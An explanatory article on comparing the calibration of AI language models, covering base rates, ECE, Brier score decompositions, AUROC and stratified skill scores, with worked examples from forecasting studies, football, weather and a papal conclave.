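# Separating base rate effects from skill when comparing the calibration of AI models

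## What is being compared when one model is called better calibrated than another?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the outcomes occur. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is calibrated at 70%. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also state probabilities, and readers use published calibration figures to rank them. But the usual figures also depend on which questions a model faced, how many it answered correctly, and which probabilities it tends to use. A model can therefore score better than another even when its probabilities are no more trustworthy.

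### Forecasts of events and self-reports

Models state probabilities in two settings. One is event forecasting, where the model gives the chance that something will happen. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, to six models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model saw only the text of the question and returned a probability of "yes". The best AI systems are now good at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin was 20 points. What a score measures matters a good deal when gaps are this small.

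In the other setting, self-report, a model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, LifeEval. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within, say, 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables. Across LifeEval and five other question sets, eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

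Both settings produce a list of probabilities and a list of ones and zeros, but the ones and zeros are determined differently. When a model forecasts an event, its forecast doesn't affect whether the event happens. If six models face the same questions, the base rate (the share of cases in which the outcome occurred) is therefore the same for all six. In a self-report, the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, so the base rate is the model's accuracy and can differ between models.

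Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, model A answers 90 correctly and model B answers 60. A is then assigning probabilities to something that happens 90% of the time, and B to something that happens 60% of the time. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore write the outcome for question $i$ as $z_i^{(m)}$, where $m$ labels the model. Event forecasts don't need this label because the outcome is the same for every forecaster.

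Whether models share a base rate depends on who supplies the answers, not on the subject of the questions. HaluEval, one of the sets that Michael and colleagues used, comes with answers already written, about half of them true and half invented, and the model only states how likely each one is to be right. The share of true answers was therefore 52% for every model. Statistically, this is event forecasting, even though the questions aren't about future events. A shared base rate also depends on every model answering every question. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of the 1,502 more recent questions, so its set was no longer quite the same as the others'.

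### The measures

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the exact definition of calibration. Write $X$ for the stated probability and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = x$$

for every value $x$ that the forecaster uses. A reliability diagram is a plot of this condition, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If a model states 80% on 50 questions and the event occurs in 35 of them, its point sits at 0.8 across and 0.7 up. That is below the diagonal, so the stated probabilities were too high.

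To turn the picture into a single number, researchers most often compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by stated probability. In each bin they take the absolute gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers (for forecasts, the share of events that happened), and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

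Say a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 answers at 60% confidence, of which 14 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The Brier score is older and simpler. It needs no bins, being just the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

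$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950, was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The modern name for this property is propriety. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes that an event has probability $q$, and states $p$, expects to score

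$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ remains whatever the forecaster states. The Brier score therefore measures more than calibration, which is only one of the three parts it splits into. If models A and B from above each state their own accuracy as their confidence in every answer, 90% for A and 60% for B, both are perfectly calibrated, but A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.24.

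Other strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\log p$ when the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ when it does not, is infinite if even one event happens that the forecaster had declared impossible. Dimitriadis and colleagues report an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

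ECE is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so a model can bring it to zero without distinguishing any case from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, even though it is equally confident in its correct and incorrect answers.

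That is why many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside ECE. Draw at random one answer that was correct and one that was wrong. AUROC is the probability that the correct one had the higher confidence, with a tie counting one half, or as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) has it,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-),$$

where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the two confidences. For event forecasts, read "happened" and "did not happen" in place of correct and wrong. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Only the order counts: divide every probability by ten and AUROC does not move, although calibration may be ruined. The experiments in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) use it for just this reason, since a model's stated numbers can be off in scale and still come in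 the right order.

When AUROC is low, filtering out errors also removes many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values for factual question answering are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation in that paper with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

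How far the measures can pull apart is easiest to see in an example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one will become Pope, which makes a hundred yes/no questions. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Working out the three measures gives:

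| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 10% for five front-runners, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

On ECE the forecaster who knows nothing about cardinals wins with a perfect result. On the other two measures the well-informed forecaster wins. (The example is a little unkind to ECE. With a single conclave and five front-runners, the 10% bin can only show a frequency of 0% or 20%, so no informed forecaster of this sort could have reached zero. But small bins of this kind are common in real test sets.)

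### What can create an apparent difference

Three things can make one model look better calibrated than another when it isn't. The first is the event mix, or the proportions of different kinds of question in the test set. If the set is full of rare events, a model that always answers "unlikely" gets a low Brier score. The second is the model's own accuracy, which affects comparisons of self-reported confidence. Models tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong, so the one that is right more often shows a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. The third is the confidence distribution, or how often a model uses each probability value. Estimates of calibration error shift with this distribution, and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) argues that they can shift enough to hide which model is better calibrated.

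Models' confidence levels can cluster in the upper half of the scale or at round numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%. In the LifeEval data, chat models without extended reasoning gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

Still, many calibration gaps are real. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both answered all 808 questions with nearly equal accuracy, 53.0% and 54.5%, but Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and Sonnet's was 53.1%. Their ECEs were 0.267 and 0.040. Almost all of Haiku's error comes from its average confidence exceeding its accuracy, which no choice of bins could remove, so it is fair to say that Sonnet was better calibrated on this task.

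### Two meanings of skill

People who compare models usually want to know which has more skill, as well as which is better calibrated. But "skill" has two meanings, which the literature does not always keep apart. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain an online guide to the subject, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which may be random chance, "no change from today", or the long-term average. The meaning of skill therefore depends on the reference. If the reference is the base rate, skill means having information beyond the base rate that helps tell one case from another. If the reference ignores the base rate, such as a forecast of 50% on every question, then knowing the base rate counts as skill too.

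In the study by Li and colleagues, a model's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. A forecast of 50% on every question has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes, while forecasting the base rate on every one of the more recent questions would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.234, which shows some skill relative to the 50% forecast but negative skill relative to the base rate. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and beat both baselines, but forecasting the base rate alone would have achieved about half of its lead over the 50% forecast.

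Li and colleagues used the base rate as their reference because "yes" and "no" are not equally common on Polymarket. That is sensible if the aim is to measure what a model gets out of the individual question, since producing a constant forecast takes no model. But the base rate in such a study is calculated from the outcomes, so nobody had it when the forecasts were due. Dimitriadis and colleagues call it the best constant forecast "ex post". A model that correctly judges in advance how often questions of a certain kind come out "yes" has got something right about the world, and for some questions there is little else to get right. Paleka and colleagues mention the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 within a given year, where the historical frequency is most of the evidence anyone has.

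The same choice comes up in self-reports, where a model's stated confidence can show how often it is wrong overall or which of its answers are wrong. If a model is right 79% of the time and attaches 79% to every answer, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. That might be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model for a job, but it would not help someone deciding which answers to check by hand. Anyone who publishes a comparison therefore has to state which meaning of skill they are using and name the reference forecast. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a model like Qwen2.5-7B showed any skill.

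## How is a forecast score split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty?

A Brier score depends on how hard the events were to predict, how well the forecaster told likely events from unlikely ones, and whether the stated numbers matched the observed frequencies. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to measure the three separately. For yes/no outcomes the result is

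$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{REL} - \mathrm{RES} + \mathrm{UNC},$$

where REL stands for reliability, RES for resolution and UNC for uncertainty.

### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one that compares the model's forecasts with two other sets of forecasts for the same events.

Suppose the model uses only a handful of different probabilities. Sort its $N$ forecasts into groups, so that the $n_k$ forecasts in group $k$ all have the same value $p_k$. Let $o_k$ be the share of group $k$ in which the event happened, and let $b$ be the base rate across all $N$ cases. If every case in group $k$ had the forecast $c$, the average squared error in that group would be

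$$(c-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k).$$

This is the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Three choices of $c$ now give three Brier scores. With $c = p_k$ we get the model's actual score. With $c = o_k$ we get the score it would have had if someone had replaced each stated probability with the frequency that went with it, which is a simple form of recalibration. With $c = b$ we get the score for stating the base rate every time. Averaging over the groups gives

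$$
\begin{aligned}
B_{\text{model}} &= \sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\left[(p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)\right]\\
B_{\text{recal}} &= \sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1-o_k)\\
B_{\text{base}} &= \sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\left[(b-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)\right] = b(1-b).
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding and subtracting the same quantities changes nothing, so

$$B_{\text{model}} = (B_{\text{model}}-B_{\text{recal}}) - (B_{\text{base}}-B_{\text{recal}}) + B_{\text{base}}.$$

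Inside each bracket the term $o_k(1-o_k)$ cancels, and what remains is Murphy's result:

$$\mathrm{REL}=\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2,\qquad \mathrm{RES}=\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(o_k-b)^2,\qquad \mathrm{UNC}=b(1-b).$$

Reliability is the penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities to the model's groups of forecasts. Resolution is how much the grouping would improve on the base rate's score if those probabilities were right. Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the base rate. The name "reliability" is unfortunate because lower values are better. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) suggest "miscalibration" as a better label.

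Take a model that states 80% on 50 questions, of which 35 come out "yes", and 20% on another 50, of which 5 do. The base rate is 40%, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both groups miss their observed frequency by 0.1, which makes reliability 0.01. Both frequencies, 70% and 10%, lie 0.3 from the base rate, which makes resolution 0.09. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, and adding up the hundred squared errors one by one gives the same number. (If a model uses hundreds of different probabilities, the analyst has to gather them into bins first, and that brings in errors of its own.)

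### Why good calibration is not enough

Psychologists who studied human forecasters in the 1970s wrote mostly about calibration. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, argued that this was a mistake, using the example of two stock market analysts. Analyst A is perfectly calibrated, so the price rises 20% of the time when A gives a 20% chance of a rise, and 70% of the time when A says 70%. When Analyst B says 20%, the price always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. An investor should still hire B, buying whenever B says 20% and selling whenever B says 70%.

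Suppose A uses the two numbers equally often, so that prices rise 45% of the time, and B judges the same stocks. A's Brier score is then 0.185 and B's is 0.558, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But B's resolution is 0.2475, the highest possible, because it equals the uncertainty. These two terms cancel, so B's whole score comes from the reliability term. Replacing B's two numbers with 100% and 0% would bring its score to zero, while no replacement for A's two numbers would bring its score below 0.185.

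The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, prove this for any correction that takes only the stated probability as its input. Poor reliability is therefore often the less serious fault, provided there are enough past forecasts to fit the correction on.

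Analyst B's forecasts also show how resolution differs from AUROC. Resolution depends only on how the forecaster groups the cases, and Yates points out that one could compute it even if the forecasts were not numbers. AUROC depends on the order of the forecasts, and B's is 0, the worst possible value. The difference matters in practice because common recalibration methods never reverse that order, so they could do no better with B's forecasts than to replace them all with 45%.

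### The skill score

Skill relative to the base rate is the share of the base-rate forecast's score that the model removes. Substituting the decomposition gives

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\mathrm{UNC}} = \frac{\mathrm{RES}-\mathrm{REL}}{\mathrm{UNC}}.$$

A model beats the base rate only if its resolution is greater than its reliability term. For the model with forecasts of 80% and 20%, skill is (0.09 − 0.01)/0.24, or one third.

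Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, gives a striking case. A statistical model forecast 384 group-stage matches in the UEFA Champions League, and Foulley scored its probabilities for home wins, draws and away wins separately:

| Outcome | Base rate | Brier score | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 43% | 0.1849 | 0.2458 | 0.0035 | 0.0644 | 25% |
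| Draw | 25% | 0.1849 | 0.1875 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 1% |
| Away win | 32% | 0.1700 | 0.2158 | 0.0047 | 0.0505 | 21% |

The Brier scores for home wins and draws are the same to four decimal places, but the model's forecasts gave a good deal of information about which home teams would win and almost none about which matches would be drawn. The draw forecasts were the best calibrated of the three outcomes, at least with the bins used here.

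Different base rates can reverse a ranking. Yates imagines two doctors who judge different patients. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13 and B has 0.23, where lower is better. The disease was present in 10% of A's patients and 45% of B's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 for A's group and 0.2475 for B's, so A did worse than a constant forecast and B did slightly better.

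Yates's conclusion that B is the more skilled of the two goes a little too far, because removing the uncertainty doesn't make outcomes equally easy to predict in the two sets of patients. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which half of all cases belong to a type where the event happens 90% of the time, and half to a type where it happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who ignores the type and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from ignoring the type, and the other 0.09 would remain even for someone who knew the type of every case. Resolution therefore can't rise above 0.16 for anyone who knows only the type, although uncertainty is 0.25. For real events nobody knows this ceiling, so low resolution can mean either a weak forecaster or events that were hard to predict.

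### The conclave, worked through

In the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, with 100 cardinals and one future Pope, the better-informed forecast was less well calibrated. The decomposition quantifies this trade-off. The base rate is 1%, so uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for any forecaster. Forecasting 1% for every cardinal produces a single group, whose frequency equals both the forecast and the base rate, so reliability and resolution are both zero and the Brier score is 0.0099.

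The other forecaster has two groups. Of the five front-runners at 10%, one became Pope, a frequency of 20%. Of the 95 others at 0.5%, none did. So

$$\mathrm{REL} = 0.05(0.10-0.20)^2 + 0.95(0.005-0)^2 \approx 0.0005,$$

$$\mathrm{RES} = 0.05(0.20-0.01)^2 + 0.95(0-0.01)^2 = 0.0019.$$

The Brier score is about 0.0085, and skill is about 14%. The forecaster gives up 0.0005 in calibration and gains 0.0019 in resolution.

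These figures come from a single election. If an outsider had won, resolution would have been almost zero and the Brier score would have been 0.0104, worse than the 0.0099 for stating 1% for everyone. The forecaster gave the five front-runners a combined chance of about 50%, and the average of the scores for the two outcomes is roughly 0.0095. That is still better than 0.0099, but by much less than the actual score was.

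### Other proper scores

None of this is peculiar to the Brier score. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. Let $s(p,q)$ be the score that a forecaster can expect from stating $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Two quantities follow from it. The entropy $e(q) = s(q,q)$ is the score that remains even for someone who states the truth. The divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q) - s(q,q)$ is the extra cost of stating $p$ instead. In terms of the groups above, the average score is

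$$\bar S = \underbrace{e(b)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\, d(b,o_k)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}\, d(p_k,o_k)}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

For the Brier score, $e(q) = q(1-q)$ and $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$, which gives Murphy's formula back. For the logarithmic score,

$$e(q) = -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),\qquad d(p,q) = q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

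Information theorists know these as the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, the conclave comes out like this:

| | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 1% for all | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0% |
| Brier, front-runners | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 | 14% |
| Logarithmic, 1% for all | 0.0560 | 0 | 0 | 0.0560 | 0% |
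| Logarithmic, front-runners | 0.0560 | 0.0070 | 0.0310 | 0.0320 | 43% |

Both scores put the front-runner forecast ahead, but its skill is three times as high on the logarithmic score. On the Brier score, nearly all the miscalibration comes from the front-runners, who were given a 10% chance when the observed frequency was 20%. On the logarithmic score, about two thirds comes from the 95 outsiders, who were given 0.5% when the observed frequency was zero. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the author names the score used. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, the logarithmic reliability term is infinite while resolution stays finite. The infinite score of the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts therefore came entirely from the reliability term.

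Bröcker also gives a condition under which all strictly proper scores must rank two forecasters' resolution the same way. If one could imitate forecaster 2 using only forecaster 1's forecasts and random noise, then forecaster 1 has at least as much information, and at least as much resolution on every strictly proper score. The better-informed forecaster can still get a worse total score if the forecasts are miscalibrated. If neither forecaster's information contains the other's, the winner may depend on the choice of score.

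Resolution also depends on the choice of reference forecast. Siegert decomposed forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, using a score related to the Brier score that applies to quantities and is measured here in degrees. With the long-run distribution of temperatures as the reference, resolution was 0.079. Summers were getting warmer, so a forecast based on the previous summer was harder to beat, and using it as the reference reduced resolution to 0.043. Reliability was 0.0016 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the reference.

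### Yates's covariance decomposition

Murphy's reliability term lumps together different kinds of miscalibration. A model that is ten points too high on everything needs a different remedy from one whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low. Yates offers a split that separates out the average error and needs no groups or bins. It starts from the fact that a mean squared difference equals the variance of the difference plus the square of its mean. With $f$ for the forecast, $y$ for the outcome and $\bar f$ for the average forecast,

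$$\mathrm{BS} = b(1-b) + (\bar f - b)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y) + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The uncertainty term is the same as Murphy's. The squared bias $(\bar f-b)^2$ measures how far forecasts are too high or too low on average, and Yates connects it with general knowledge of the subject. Unlike most people, a banker knows roughly what share of personal loans end in default. The covariance shows whether forecasts are higher when the event is going to happen. It equals $(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)\,b(1-b)$, where $\bar f_1$ is the average forecast for events that happened and $\bar f_0$ the average for those that did not.

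Variance in the forecasts worsens the score, but some is unavoidable because a forecaster has to vary the forecasts to give higher ones to the events that happen. For a given gap $\bar f_1-\bar f_0$ between the mean forecasts for events that happen and events that don't, the minimum variance is $(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)^2\,b(1-b)$. Yates calls the rest excess variance, which is the scatter among forecasts for cases with the same outcome.

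The model that forecasts 80% and 20% has an average forecast of 50%, while the base rate is 40%. The squared bias is 0.01, which equals the model's entire reliability term, so subtracting ten percentage points from every forecast would calibrate it perfectly.

Yates tried the method on 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities, who forecast 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 13 of the games, so forecasting that base rate every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine people did better, and fifteen did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. On average, the group underrated the home team's chances by 14 percentage points, and their forecasts varied about ten times as much as their small ability to pick winners required. The best forecaster, who scored 0.176, had a larger average bias than the worst, who scored 0.369. The difference in their scores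 came mainly from the covariance and the scatter. The best forecaster's probabilities were 28 percentage points higher for home teams that won than for those that lost, while the worst forecaster's were 7.5 points lower.

Even an ideal forecaster has some excess variance, so Yates is too harsh in interpreting it as a response to things that have nothing to do with the event. In the example with the two types of case, someone who correctly states 90% and 10% has an excess variance of 0.058, because some 10% events happen and some 90% events don't. Merkle and Hartman add that excess variance depends on the covariance, which makes it hard to compare between forecasters.

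The formula also makes it look as if forecasters should keep their variance as low as possible. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites it to avoid this impression. With $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes,

$$\mathrm{BS} = (\sigma_f-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\bigl(\sigma_f\sigma_y-\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)\bigr) + (\bar f-b)^2.$$

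None of the three terms can be negative, so a perfect score requires all three to be zero. This means the forecasts must vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them, and have the same average. The rearranged version describes perfection more clearly than the original, but it is less helpful for judging real forecasters, who can't reach perfection. The ideal forecaster of the two types still gets 0.01 for mismatched variance and 0.08 for imperfect correlation, and would only do worse by spreading the forecasts further to match the outcomes. The rearranged version also has no separate term for the base rate, so it is a poor choice for comparing scores from different sets of events.

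Yates's algebra also settles whether reliability and resolution are independent, as some psychologists had written. Setting his formula equal to Murphy's gives

$$\mathrm{REL} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + (\bar f-b)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y) + \mathrm{RES}.$$

The reliability term contains resolution, so the two are not independent. In the conclave example, a forecaster who states a single probability has only one frequency to match, and each further distinction they draw adds another probability that can be wrong.

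### Two ways to arrange the same data

Behind all these formulas lies a table that counts how often each forecast went with each outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, describe two ways of factoring it:

$$P(f,y) = P(y\mid f)\,P(f) = P(f\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The calibration-refinement factorization, $P(y\mid f)\,P(f)$, multiplies how often the event followed each stated probability by how often the forecaster used that probability. A reliability diagram shows the first factor, and Murphy's decomposition summarizes both. The likelihood-base rate factorization, $P(f\mid y)\,P(y)$, conditions on the outcome instead. It consists of a histogram of forecasts for events that happened, another for events that did not, and the base rate.

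Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, shows that 25 numbers fully describe such a table when 13 probabilities are allowed and there are two outcomes. The table has 26 cells, but their shares add up to one, so the last share follows from the others. Splitting the table by outcome gives 24 numbers for the two histograms and one for the base rate. Splitting it by forecast gives 12 numbers for how often the forecaster used each probability and 13 for the observed frequencies. This second split has no separate number for the base rate, and a change in the base rate can shift all 25 numbers.

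For example, if the base rate falls from 40% to 10% and both histograms of the 80%-and-20% model stay the same, the model still forecasts 80% for 87.5% of the events that happen and for 25% of those that don't.

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Event frequency when it states 80% | 70% | 28% |
| Event frequency when it states 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Reliability | 0.0100 | 0.1072 |
| Resolution | 0.0900 | 0.0147 |
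| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.1825 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gap between average forecasts, $\bar f_1-\bar f_0$ | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All three of Murphy's components change, and reliability becomes ten times as large, although the model treats each kind of case exactly as before. Only the AUROC and the gap between average forecasts stay the same, because they depend solely on the two histograms. So reliability and resolution still depend on the base rate, even though uncertainty has its own term.

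The histograms may change when the base rate changes. A forecaster who learns that events have become rarer will lower their forecasts, and rarer events may also be easier or harder to predict. A change in the proportions of the two outcomes alone does not affect measures based on the histograms, but a change in the kind of event can.

Brown's data show that forecasts with less average bias can be worse at separating events from non-events. Two experienced forecasters gave probabilities of aircraft icing near large American cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead averaged 52%, and icing occurred 52% of the time. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours averaged 46%, but icing occurred only 35% of the time. Yet the short-range forecasts separated the cases about twice as well. They averaged 29 points higher when icing occurred than when it did not, compared with 14 points for the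 outlooks.

### Matching claims to components

When a developer says a model is better at stating probabilities, the claim is usually about one of these components, and the other two are weak evidence for it.

| Claim about the model | What to look at |
|---|---|
| Events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time | Reliability |
| It distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones | Resolution, with AUROC to check the order |
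| It adds something to the base rate | Skill score, (RES − REL)/UNC |
| It doesn't lean towards "yes" overall | Bias of the average forecast |
| It has a lower Brier score than a model tested on other events | Uncertainty, before anything else |

If two models forecast the same events, uncertainty is the same for both and does not affect the comparison. Merkle and Hartman note that if the two models also have equal Brier scores, neither can be better on both reliability and resolution. A developer who reports only that one of these models is better calibrated omits that its resolution is worse by the same amount.

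Self-reports need more care because the base rate is the model's own accuracy. The two models from earlier that stated their accuracy as their confidence, 90% and 60%, had Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.24. Reliability and resolution are zero for both, so the whole difference comes from the uncertainty term. That term reflects the events rather than the forecaster in event forecasting, but in a self-report it reflects how many questions the model got right. Getting more questions right is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how well the model judges its own answers.

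Resolution also changes meaning. Yates uses the example of asking people whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. For perfect resolution, they would have to know exactly which of their answers were wrong, and it is hard to see how they could know that without knowing the right answers. With only two options they couldn't, since anyone who knew that "Panama" was wrong would have said "Suez". The problem is smaller with open questions, because a model asked for the canal's length in kilometres can give its answer a low probability of being right and still have no better number to offer.

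## How does the mix of events change the result?

Test sets for AI forecasters usually mix several kinds of question, including some about events that almost never happen and others that are close to a coin toss. When an analyst pools them into one score, a model scores better just for knowing which kind is which, and the size of the gain depends on the proportion of each kind. Meteorologists ran into this problem early because they pool forecasts from places with different climates.

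### Two islands without a weather service

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where the most anyone can know about the weather is the local climate. Daily maximum temperatures vary around an average of +α on the warm island and −α on the cold one, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. For each forecast, Hamill and Juras drew 100 temperatures at random from that island's climate and used the share above zero as the probability, so the forecasts contain no information about the weather on any particular day.

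They then pooled 40,000 simulated days and calculated skill in the usual way, relative to the overall base rate of 50%. Skill was zero when α was zero and rose towards its maximum as the two climates moved apart, even though the forecasts were still random draws.

A little algebra shows how large the effect is. Let $p$ be the chance of a day above zero on the warm island, so that it is $1-p$ on the cold one. Apart from some noise from using only 100 draws, the forecasts are simply $p$ and $1-p$. The Brier score is $p(1-p)$ on both islands, while forecasting 50% everywhere scores 0.25. Pooled skill is therefore

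$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2.$$

AUROC rises too, because it compares a random day above zero with a random day below zero, and the two days often come from different islands. With probability $p^2$, the day above zero comes from the warm island and the other from the cold island, and the forecasts are in the right order. With probability $2p(1-p)$, both days come from the same island, which counts as one half, like a tie. AUROC is therefore $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$.

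| α | Chance of the event, warm and cold island | Pooled Brier skill | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84%, 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98%, 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On either island alone, skill is 0 and AUROC is 0.5 in every row. Hamill and Juras point out that the inflated scores also make models harder to compare. If a forecaster can score 0.91 just by knowing the climate, a good forecaster and a mediocre one will both score close to 1.

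### Scoring each stratum separately

Their remedy is to divide the cases into strata, which are groups with a similar base rate, and to compare each forecast with the base rate of its own stratum. Let $w_s$ be the share of cases in stratum $s$, $b_s$ its base rate and $\mathrm{BS}_s$ the model's Brier score there. Hamill and Juras offer two formulas for skill, a ratio of averages and an average of ratios:

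$$\text{Ratio of averages} = 1-\frac{\sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{BS}_s}{\sum_s w_s\,b_s(1-b_s)},$$

$$\text{Average of ratios} = \sum_s w_s\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}_s}{b_s(1-b_s)}\right).$$

For AUROC, they calculate the value within each stratum and average the results with the same weights. On the two islands, all three methods correctly show that the forecasters have no skill.

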